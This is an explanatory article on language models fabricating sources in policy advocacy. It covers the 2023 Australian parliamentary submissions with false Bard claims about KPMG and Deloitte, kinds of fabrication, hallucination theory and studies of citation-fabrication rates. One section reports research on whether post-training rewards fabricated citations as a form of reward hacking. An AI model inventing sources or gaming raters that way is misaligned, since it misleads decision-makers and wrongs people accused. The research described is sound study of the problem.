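# AI-Generated Advocacy and Fabricated Evidence in Policy Debates

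## What is machine-generated advocacy with fabricated evidence?

Machine-generated advocacy is text written wholly or largely by a language model and used to influence a public decision, such as a letter to a parliamentary committee, a comment on a draft regulation or a consultant's report to a ministry. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text by continuing a passage with likely words. A plausible reference is likely text whether or not the work exists, so a model can include a false source that nobody asked for. Fabricated evidence means studies, quotations, court cases or people that do not exist and, in a looser sense, real sources that do not say what the text claims. People fabricated evidence before computers existed, but language models have made it much easier to do and possible to do by accident.

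### The Bard submissions of 2023

In June 2023 a joint committee of the Australian parliament began an inquiry into misconduct at the country's large accounting, audit and consultancy firms. The inquiry followed a scandal at PwC over confidential government tax plans, and it also covered the other "big four" firms, Deloitte, EY and KPMG. The committee asked for written submissions by 31 August (Parliament of Australia, *Ethics and Professional Accountability*). Two submissions came from groups of accounting academics who wanted regulatory reform. James Guthrie, an emeritus professor at Macquarie University, contributed to both and had used Google Bard, a chatbot later renamed Gemini, to research examples of misconduct.

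Bard produced several false claims about KPMG and Deloitte, which academics presented as case studies. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, went through the false claims. *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* (2023), from the trade site Consultancy.com.au, also gave the correct facts.

| What the academics claimed | What was true |
|---|---|
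| KPMG was complicit in a wage-theft scandal at the 7-Eleven shops, and several partners resigned | KPMG's only work for 7-Eleven was a data project, and no partner left over the affair |
| KPMG audited the Commonwealth Bank during a financial-planning scandal | KPMG never audited the bank |
| Deloitte was involved in a "NAB financial planning scandal" at National Australia Bank | There was no such Deloitte scandal |
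| The liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed builder, were suing Deloitte over its audits | Deloitte was Probuild's administrator, not its auditor, and faced no such suit |
| Deloitte audited Patisserie Valerie, a British café chain with falsified accounts | Grant Thornton was the auditor |
| Deloitte was auditing the bank Westpac at the time of a scandal | Deloitte never audited Westpac |

Guthrie had started using Bard that week and had not checked its output, according to Going Concern's *Academics Let AI Ruthlessly Slander Big 4 Firms*.

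The firms were the obvious victims. KPMG's chief, Andrew Yates, wrote to the committee that false information on the public record could affect the livelihoods of more than 10,000 staff. The firms could not sue because parliamentary privilege, which shields what people tell a parliament from legal action, covered the submissions once the committee had accepted them. Guthrie's co-authors suffered too, and their corrected text attributed the errors to his use of Bard. The blunder also hurt the cause they were all arguing for. Consultancy.com.au called it a "golden opportunity" for firms that had spent months on the defensive. The firms had been on the defensive for real reasons, which gave the academics plenty of true material to work with. The first recommendation in the committee's report, Parliament of Australia's *Ethics and Professional Accountability* (2024), was to keep PwC out of government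 tenders until several investigations had finished, including one by the Tax Practitioners Board.

Nobody in parliament caught the errors. The committee published the submissions, and the firms objected after reading them. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* reports that Senator Richard Colbeck later described this sequence at a hearing. Colbeck did not name the firms or the people who wrote the submissions, but the details match. He said committee staff had little capacity to check such things and the matter "got sorted" only after the accused party protested. Richard Pye, the clerk of the Senate, added that the contents had "seemed plausible". Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1*, the official list of submissions, records replies from KPMG, EY and PwC to both submissions, a reply from Deloitte to one, letters from Guthrie, and a new version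 in place of each original. Guthrie apologised without reservation and wrote that he now realised AI output could sound authoritative and be wrong.

(Press reports often place the episode in a Senate inquiry. A Senate committee was indeed running its own inquiry into consultants that year, and Guthrie and two of the same colleagues wrote to it as well, but the Parliament of Australia's list for that inquiry shows no replaced version of their submission.)

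### Kinds of fabrication

Most of Bard's errors falsely linked a real firm to a real company, and sometimes to a real scandal. Many later cases have involved errors in references instead, and it helps to have a name for each type. In the examples below, which are all made up, a small town is considering a ban on leaf blowers and a residents' group writes in to support it.

- A *fabricated citation* refers to a work that does not exist. The group cites "Okafor and Lindqvist (2019), Leaf-blower noise and infant sleep, *Journal of Municipal Acoustics*". There is no such article, and no such journal.
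- A *misattributed citation* gives a real author, title or journal a work that does not belong to it. The group credits the World Health Organization with a noise survey that a maker of ear defenders carried out.
- An *unsupporting citation* refers to a real work that does not say what the group cites it for. A genuine study of hearing loss becomes proof that leaf blowers deafen children, although the researchers tested only adult factory workers.
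- An *invented quotation* gives a real person words that the person never spoke or wrote. The mayor, according to the group, told a local paper that "these machines have no place in a civilised street". The mayor never said so.
- An *invented person* is a witness, expert or supporter who does not exist. The group attaches a letter from "Margaret Hale, district nurse for 22 years". No nurse of that name has ever worked in the district.

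These examples vary in how much work it takes to expose them. A librarian can expose the Okafor and Lindqvist article in a few minutes by searching for it and finding nothing. The ear-defender survey takes longer because it is real, and the checker has to notice that the wrong name is attached to it. The hearing-loss study also exists, so someone has to read it and know enough to see that findings about factory workers can't be assumed to apply to children. Several of the Bard claims were hard to check for the same reason. A committee clerk who searched for Patisserie Valerie's accounts would have found abundant coverage of a real scandal and might well have stopped checking.

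In September 2026, the Australian news agency AAP examined Facebook videos that appeared to show members of parliament raising contentious questions in the chamber. Summers found in *Fake parliament clips stir up concern over contentious policies* that the clips were AI-generated and that the politicians in them did not exist.

### Machine-written, false and disguised

People who complain about AI in public debate tend to conflate three objections: a machine wrote the text, the text is false, and the text conceals who is behind it. Any one of these can be true when the other two are not.

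A text can be machine-written, accurate and open about its origin. At the same hearing, Pye warned against dismissing AI-assisted submissions out of hand, because the technology can help people who would otherwise struggle to put a case to parliament. South Oxfordshire District Council, in England, takes the same view. Its instructions ask people who use AI to declare it, review the text and take full responsibility for its accuracy. The council then decides on the information and evidence in front of it, whether or not AI helped to prepare them.

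A text can also be false when a person wrote it and nobody disguised its source. For example, a retired engineer who misremembers a bridge's load limit can mislead the council in a letter signed under their own name.

Disguised advocacy is also older than chatbots. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the US Federal Communications Commission took comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Free Press, a campaign group that supported the rule, later highlighted the New York attorney general's discovery of a secret effort, using broadband industry money, to flood the proceeding with paid-for comments and create a false impression of public opposition to the rule. Such comments misrepresented who was speaking, regardless of whether their arguments were sound. Campaigners call this *astroturfing*, organised advocacy that passes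 for the spontaneous views of independent people.

The Bard submissions were partly machine-written and partly false, but the academics signed them and named Bard in the text as a tool they had used. Only checking the claims themselves would have helped, and two popular remedies would not have. A rule requiring authors to disclose AI use would have changed nothing, because the academics had already disclosed it. A machine-text detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, could at best have detected the AI use they had acknowledged.

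### Negligence and intent

Guthrie was negligent, meaning that he failed to take the care the situation demanded. Bard carried a warning that it might produce false information, and anyone making serious accusations against named firms should check them, whatever tool suggested them. But nothing in the record suggests that he knew the cases were false, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, classes the episode as unintentional. To deceive, a person must know that the evidence is false, or set out to obtain false evidence, and then use it.

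You can rarely tell from the text alone whether a fabrication was deliberate. A fabricated citation looks the same whether a researcher failed to check it or a lobbyist ordered it, so calling it "fabricated" doesn't imply intent. Proof of intent usually comes from payments, instructions, false names or messages between the people involved. A state attorney general's investigation provided such evidence in the net neutrality case. The kind of fabrication can also be a clue. A model can insert a false article into a bibliography without anyone intending it, but someone has to set out to make a video of a nonexistent politician speaking in parliament, though they may want clicks rather than a change in the law.

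A committee that believes a false claim is equally misled whether or not the author meant to deceive it. Intent matters when deciding what should happen to the author afterwards.

### Four routes to a decision

Evidence reaches public decisions by several roads, and the checks along them are very uneven.

*Submissions to legislatures.* A committee announces an inquiry and invites anyone to write in. In Australia, the members then decide whether to accept and publish what they receive, according to independent senator David Pocock's *Important information about making a submission*. The Parliament of Australia's checklist for authors covers whether they have addressed the terms of reference, summarised a long text and kept their contact details out of the main part, but not whether their sources are real. Pye confirmed that the Senate made no routine use of tools to spot AI-generated passages.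 In practice, then, checking falls to whoever a submission accuses. That worked against Bard's inventions because they named large firms with lawyers who read the record. Nobody has the same reason to challenge a made-up study of wind farms or infant sleep, because it accuses no one. Such studies have since appeared in Senate submissions. The ANU Institute for Climate, Energy and Disaster Solutions' *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* describes submissions in which a campaign group cited articles that do not exist, and Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026) warns that parliamentarians may end up making decisions based on evidence of that kind.

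*Comments on proposed rules.* Before a US federal agency issues a regulation, the law generally requires it to let interested people submit written data, views or arguments. The agency must consider every relevant submission and put it in a public file. Agency staff are therefore in a position to check references, and they have some reason to check those they plan to rely on, because opponents can challenge the final rule in court. They also have to get through all the comments. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addresses that workload. It treats bulk comments, comments written by software and comments submitted under someone else's name as separate problems, and its recommendations include tools that remove duplicates. None of these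 categories covers an original comment from a real person that cites a nonexistent study.

*Commissioned reports.* A government pays for the evidence, usually from a consultancy or a university, and expects the supplier to have checked it. The department that ordered the work can check it again on delivery, but it often hires an outside expert because it lacks the time or knowledge to do the job itself. Deloitte, a victim of Bard's output in 2023, was itself found to have delivered AI-generated errors two years later. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that Australia's finance department was reviewing the firm's place on the list of approved suppliers after numerous such errors came to light in an A$439,000 report for the employment department. The employment department had known about some AI use beforehand. Deloitte (2025), in a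 letter to the finance department, says that the employment department consented to a ChatGPT-based tool, on its own systems, for analysing computer code, but this consent did not amount to a check of the footnotes. Rachel George, who teaches international relations at Stanford, thinks that governments could require an audit of references before publication, much as they require financial audits before publishing budgets. Her *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (2026) describes current safeguards as a patchwork that relies heavily on voluntary disclosure and goodwill.

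*Court filings.* When a lawyer cites an earlier case, the opposing lawyer has every incentive to look it up, and the judge can check it too. Both sides use the same case-law databases, and lawyers who mislead a court risk penalties. These checks make litigation the best guarded of the four routes, which is probably one reason so many known fabrications come from it. The checks still fail sometimes. George points to a US ruling that relied on nonexistent cases and stood until an appeals court vacated it. Bodies that make court-like decisions can be vulnerable too. In September 2026, The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reported that a document Tasmania's parole board used to justify restricting a convicted woman's contact with the media contained invented case law. The discovery helped to overturn the ban, and the state's attorney-general asked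 the board to explain itself.

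## Why do language models invent sources?

A language model writes an invented reference in the same way as a correct one. Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software around it picks one, usually from among the likeliest, and the next step begins with that token added to the text. Suppose the residents' group that wants to ban leaf blowers asks a chatbot with no web access for a study showing that the noise disturbs infants' sleep. The reference might take shape like this:

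1. The first token has to begin a surname. Surnames of people who publish on noise or sleep get high probabilities, because they often stand near those words in the training text.
2. That surname makes some co-authors likelier than others. Then comes the year, and since most of this literature is recent, "2019" is a likely choice.
3. The title takes its words from the request ("noise", "infant", "sleep") and its form from thousands of other academic titles.
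4. The journal is one that prints work of this kind, and the volume and page numbers have the right number of digits.

The model chooses each word to fit the text before it, and no step checks whether the finished reference matches a real source. This hardly matters with famous papers, because the training text contains the whole reference many times. After the author and the first words of the title, the true continuation is far likelier than any other. With an obscure paper, the model has little more than the general pattern of a reference, which also fits many papers that don't exist. If a field offers 50 plausible lead authors, 20 journals, 10 years and 1,000 plausible titles, they combine into 10 million references, of which at most about 1,000 can be real, one for each title.

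The errors that researchers find fit this account. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models without web search to supply it. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented, probably because later papers tend to cite "Smith et al.", so the other names are rare in the training text. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the database number of an orthodontics paper. The models were not copying earlier fabrications either, since fifty of the passages had carried a fabricated citation in print and the new inventions bore little resemblance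 to those.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) also found that author names were the least accurate part of a reference, based on 108,000 computer-science references from nine models. For one model, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell correct entries from wrong ones. A probe trained on author names worked well on author names but did little better than chance on titles, journals or years. Errors in different parts of a reference therefore seem to arise separately, which would explain why the year can be right when the journal is wrong. All nine models also became less accurate when the researchers requested 15 references at a time instead of five, so a campaigner who requests a long bibliography can expect a higher proportion of errors.

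### Facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate for certain kinds of fact. Their argument uses an old statistical result. A naturalist who nets 100 butterflies, 20 of them from species caught only once, should expect about 20% of the next catch to belong to new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, about 20% of the birthdays in fresh text of the same kind will be new to the model. A *calibrated* model, whose probabilities match how often things occur in real text, must therefore produce birthdays that were not in its training text about 20% of the time. It cannot tell which of these are true, and since 364 of the 365 possible dates are false for each person, nearly all of them will be wrong.

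Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the set, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability under these conditions:

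- The facts are arbitrary, so nobody could work one out from the others.
- Each question has a single correct answer and a single way of writing it.
- The training data contain no errors.
- The model faces the same mix of questions that it trained on.

Real training data do contain errors, so real models may well do worse.

If a model is trained on 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, then s is 0.20 and E is 364. The second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. If δ is 0.01, the model must get at least 17% of birthday questions wrong. The bound is weaker with less data. With only a million statements and the same share of singletons, the third term grows to about 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum drops below 7%.

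It also applies only to a calibrated model that has had just its initial training on raw text. A program that looked up a fixed list of facts and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never be wrong, though it would be a poor model of language. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a "fact" is whatever the training distribution can produce. A model that repeats a popular myth makes no error by that standard.

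Kalai and Vempala themselves point out that their bound does not force a model to invent references, because few published references occur only once in the training text. Scholars advertise their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause instead, since a model has to store a great deal besides article titles.

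Models still seem more likely to invent references when the real work is rarely mentioned. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and could not match 74% of the recent references to a real work, compared with 55% of the seminal ones. All ten models did worse on recent work, which other texts have had less time to mention. Naser also asked the same questions without requesting references and found no formal citations in 3,030 responses, concluding that asking for references causes models to invent them. But that check counted only fairly complete references, so it would have missed a loose one such as "a 2019 Danish study found".

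### Why guessing pays

After initial training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This stage, called post-training, could in principle teach a model to leave a gap where it has no source. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete reward guessing instead. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so even a 2% chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

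A penalty for errors changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To set the threshold at a chosen confidence *t*, the examiner makes the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*):

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Better choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
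| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The paper prints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to state such a threshold in each question. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does in real use, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies so much between users. Errors in a parliamentary submission would deserve a high penalty, since an invented study does far more damage there than a missing footnote.

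The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what would maximise a score. Whether this is why today's models invent references is an empirical question. Models can learn to decline to give a reference. Two of the 26 that Topaz and colleagues tested often did so, while the rest rarely or never did.

### Is it reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. A rater who doesn't open the references can't distinguish a well-sourced answer from one that only looks well sourced, so an answer with invented sources can score well. Naboulsi (2026) tested whether post-training had taught models to exploit this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, and registered the hypotheses and methods before querying any model.

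The study used 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but seldom-cited ones, and a third were unanswerable. For the unanswerable questions, Naboulsi made up works, then searched four databases for similar titles and meanings to make sure that no real work matched. Any source a model gave for these questions had to be false or irrelevant, and the honest response was to give none.

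Twelve open models from three families answered the questions. Each family included a base model and versions from three later training stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers; preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour answers that raters prefer; and a final stage that in two of the families was reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for its outputs. Naboulsi's first main prediction was that fabrication would rise most steeply through these stages on the obscure questions, where an honest model ought to abstain and the incentive to invent a source is strongest. The second was that asking for citations would raise fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models.

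The reward-hacking account's first prediction was that fabrication would increase less on well-known questions than on obscure ones, but it increased by about as much on both. On the obscure questions, the estimated share of responses with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. With the original twelve models, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi added three more models, which raised that chance to 83%, and the increase was then slightly larger on the well-known questions.

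The second prediction held. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the fabrication rate in post-trained models went from 34% of responses to 74%. A request for an equally long answer that did not mention sources produced 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. In base models the rate fell from 9% to under 1%, mainly because they stopped citing anything. (One base model added later fabricated more when asked, like the post-trained ones, and Naboulsi does not know why.)

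Naboulsi also built a simple automatic rater that judged citations only by surface features, without checking whether they existed. It rated the post-trained answer higher in 86% of pairs. This preference nearly disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the rater was rewarding quantity. A careless reward like this would favour models that fabricate more.

Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", which may be slightly generous to the hypothesis. Most of the increase appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model by imitation, and before the stages that optimise for preferences or rewards. Following instructions would also produce these results, because a model trained to do so will supply two citations when asked for two, even if it can't look anything up. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training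 and see whether the rate of fabrication changes. The percentages are also rough, because an AI judge with web search decided which doubtful citations were real, and one person checked a sample of its decisions. The study included none of the leading companies' closed models.

Chen and colleagues compared only one base model with its instruction-tuned version, and the two were about equally inaccurate. This need not contradict the rise, because they told every model to fill in a fixed number of references, which left no room to abstain. Both results make sense if post-training changes how readily a model offers a source but has little effect on how many sources it can recall.

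### What search changes

Retrieval lets a model search documents or the web before it answers, which helps when it can't recall a source. The model can then copy a real record instead of composing a plausible one, but errors persist for several reasons.

If a search finds nothing useful, a model trained under the usual scoring still gains by guessing, as Kalai and colleagues note. A model may also rely on memory even when search is available. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three search-equipped models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. The models got 84% of the individual details right but only 51% of the references entirely right, and accuracy on details was 28 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this gap to memory,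 though search engines had also had less time to index the newest papers.

Even when a search finds the right source, the model usually writes out the reference token by token, and it can replace a correct word with a more probable one. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a model with web search that changed the author name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad". About 7% of the model's entries contained plausible inventions like this. None did when it could query a bibliographic database directly, and the best results came when software copied the record into the file without passing it through the model.

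A model that uses retrieval can also repeat a falsehood that somebody else wrote. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recalls that Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

Training a model with a search tool may even lead it to invent more sources when it has to work without one. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, tested models without internet access and found that those released in 2026 cited far more than their 2025 predecessors and produced more fake references per response. The paper suggests that the newer models learned to cite while they had a search tool and keep citing without one, but presents this as a guess because the two generations differ in many other ways.

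### Asking for support for a fixed conclusion

Advocates seldom ask open questions. They usually want sources for a position they already hold, and there is good reason to expect that this makes models invent more. A model can truthfully answer "What does leaf-blower noise do to infants?" whatever the research shows, but it may have no truthful way to fulfill "find me three studies proving that it harms them." If only one such study exists, the most plausible-looking way to complete the list is to add two invented titles that state the desired result.

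There is little direct evidence on whether asking a model to argue for a fixed conclusion makes it invent evidence more often. *Tailored Truths* (2025), which tested a model's ability to win arguments, reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, readily backed its case with realistic but false statistics, complete with sources. But the prompt had told the model to use statistics and make them look as realistic as possible, so the result cannot show that a fixed conclusion raises the rate of invention. Topaz and colleagues unintentionally tested something close to the advocate's request when they gave models a finished passage and asked for the reference to go with it. More than half of all responses named a paper that the researchers could not find. However, they had no comparison group of open questions and did not check whether the real papers supported the passage.

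Naboulsi's experiment comes closest to a proper test, but it varied the demand for citations without specifying which conclusion they should support. It therefore supports only the narrower claim that asking a post-trained model for sources makes it fabricate more. We don't yet know whether asking for sources on one side increases fabrication further. An experimenter could test this by asking the same model for the same number of references on each question three times, once for evidence in favour, once for evidence against, and once without specifying a side.

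## How often do language models invent sources?

Measured fabrication rates range from about 1% to 98%. The low figures come from chatbots that search the web, and the high ones from small models that answer without searching. The rates also depend heavily on how researchers prompt the models and count fabrications.

### Models working from memory

The usual baseline is *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics of the kind American universities set for first-year students, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They then searched library databases and publishers' websites for all 636 references. GPT-3.5, which was free at the time, had fabricated 55% of its references, and GPT-4, which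 required a subscription, had fabricated 18%. GPT-4 did far worse on book chapters, inventing 70% of the 23 it cited. Of GPT-4's references to real works, 24% gave a wrong year, page number or other important detail, so about 62% of all its references were both real and correct.

Three larger studies from 2026 tested newer models, and many of these did worse than GPT-4 had, though often on harder tasks.

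*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on references in 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt named a field and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, and the models produced about 332,000 usable ones in total. Software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and classed the reference as invalid if it found no close match. The invalid share ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, and was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

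In their biomedical test, Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models to supply the reference missing from a passage, and collected 24,518 responses. In 55% of them, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. The five models first released in 2026 averaged 35.3%, and gave a reference that was correct in every detail in only 31.8% of responses.

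Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models in four academic fields. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%).

### Tools that search

These rates are weak evidence of how often an assistant that can look things up will invent sources. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of how well models remember who wrote a paper, explicitly warns against applying its results to such assistants. Tests of tools with retrieval mostly find fewer invented sources, but they still find some.

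Magesh and colleagues (2025) found a rate of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, which query a database of cases before they answer, according to Naboulsi. Naboulsi considers this early and much-quoted figure more troubling than the rates for ordinary chatbots because the tools had access to the right records. Later papers differ about what the figure measures. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, describes it as the share of responses with false citations. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, cite the same work for "erroneous outputs" in about one query in six, which could include a real case cited for a wrong statement of the law. It is therefore safer not to treat the figure as a rate of invented cases.

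Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked ChatGPT-5 each of 70 questions about orthopaedic treatment five times, with web search available. They classed 7.1% of its 2,736 references as fabricated and found 49% correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 responses had a reference list with no errors.

They did not record how often ChatGPT searched the web, which may matter a great deal. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models and let each model decide whether to search. GPT-5.3 searched on 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

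In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten AI search tools cited when answering research questions. When a link failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the link as invented if the archive had no copy, because a page that once existed would probably have left one. By this test, 3.0% to 13.3% of links were invented, depending on the tool.

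Two of the ten systems were deep-research agents, which search many times and then write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search models. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler models. The evidence that deep research increases invention therefore depends on one product. In a further experiment, three models could run a link checker and correct themselves before answering, which cut their confirmed broken links to under 1%.

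Amani and colleagues found the lowest rate, with 1% to 2% of cited links probably invented. They analysed chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, as well as their own experiments. Their rate is lower than Rao and colleagues' partly because they used a narrower definition. They counted a link only if the website reported that the page did not exist, whereas Rao and colleagues also counted unarchived links that failed for most other reasons, such as a server error.

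Xu and colleagues got a very different result. When they turned search on, the average share of invalid citations rose only slightly, from 53% to 55%, while GPT-5's rose from 43% to 59%. However, they controlled search through a third-party service, so they may not have tested the search tools in the companies' own products.

| Study | Models tested | Task | Search | Share of what | Fabricated or invalid |
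|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Student literature reviews | No | References | 55%, 18% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | Lists for computer-science fields | Off and on | References | 14–95% |
| Naser | 10 | Lists for four academic fields | No | References | 11–57% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 | One missing biomedical reference | No | Responses | 10–98% (2026 models: 35%) |
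| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | Orthopaedic questions | Available | References | 7% |
| Rao and colleagues | 10 | Research questions | Yes | Links | 3–13% |
| Amani and colleagues | Four chatbots and their models | Everyday chats | Yes | Links | 1–2% |

The newest models whose references any of these studies checked date from May 2026, so current models may do better.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

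An error rate can change more than tenfold depending on whether it is calculated per claim or per answer. Das and colleagues tested eight experimental systems that answer legal questions from a fixed set of texts. For the best one, built on GPT-5, 1.5% of claims about European data-protection law were unsupported by the reference answer. But its answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20.1% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. A company selling the system could truthfully advertise the lower figure while a critic quoted the higher one. Naboulsi's 74% for post-trained models is likewise the share of responses with at least one false citation, so it can't be compared directly with Naser's figure, which is a share of individual references.

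Rates also vary by field. In Xu and colleagues' test, the invalid share averaged 29% for research on language processing and 80% for digital libraries. Naser found 27% for language processing and AI but 50% for structural engineering. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o reviewed research on mental disorders. According to Naser's summary, the model fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. The literature on a local bypass or a fishing quota is usually thin, so people writing to a committee about one should expect rates towards the upper end.

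The studies also differed in how strongly the prompts demanded references. Xu and colleagues told the models to supply an exact number of references and not to return an empty list, so a model could not leave out a reference it didn't have without disobeying. They describe their results as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of ordinary use. Amani and colleagues studied chats in which most users were presumably not asking for a bibliography.

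Then there is the question of what counts as invalid. Naser gave each reference a score for how closely its title, authors and year matched a real record, and required 80 points out of 100. By that standard 42% of all the references failed. With the bar at 65 points the figure drops to 17%, and the range across models shrinks from 11–57% to 9–24%. Only 2.5% of the references bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed work. That last figure is surely too low as an estimate of fabrication, since a model can invent a title that happens to resemble a real one, but 42% is too high. When another AI model searched the web for 75 of the references scoring between 65 and 79, it found 71 of them to be genuine. (The rates that Naser reported for "recent" and "seminal" references, 74% and 55%, both exceed the overall 42%, so they presumably cover only part of the data. Naser does not explain the difference.)

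Other studies defined fabrication differently. Walters and Wilder counted near-matches as real works and reported the errors separately. Bernstein and colleagues counted a study as fabricated if it was missing from PubMed, the main index of medical research, so their method would misclassify a real report that PubMed doesn't list.

An incomplete database can even account for all the apparent fabrication. Ovcharov asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked the statutes they cited against a database compiled from court decisions. Between 15% and 21% of the citations appeared to be invented. Ten weeks later, after the database had grown enormously, the figure for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%. All 54 distinct citations flagged using the smaller database named real articles of law. The ranking of the four models also changed, and the differences between them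 were not statistically reliable with either version of the database.

Averages also depend on which models the researchers chose. Whenever Topaz and colleagues tested several sizes of model from one developer, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Including a few more small models would have raised their 55% average without changing the results for the large ones.

Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies. As a rough guide, a leading chatbot probably invents 1% to 10% of its references when it actually searches for sources. Without search, 10% to 50% is more likely.

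### When a model declines

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in Topaz and colleagues' test, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of responses, with the explanation that it could not supply reliable details. When it gave a reference, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. Of every 100 requests, about 52 ended in a refusal, 10 in an invented paper and 38 in a real one.

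Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that hardly ever declined, invented a paper in 13.0% of its responses and named a real one in at least 84%. The two fabrication rates are too close to separate, because the margin of error for Opus 4.8 runs from 6.3% to 14.4%. Sonnet 4.5 thus supplied more than twice as many real papers at about the same rate of invention per request. (It was careless about their details, though, and got everything right in only 19.9% of responses.)

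Opus 4.8 may have invented fewer sources because it could decline. Nobody knows what it would have written for the passages it refused, but if those were the hardest ones, forcing it to answer would have produced more inventions. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the same passages twice, once with permission to decline and once without.

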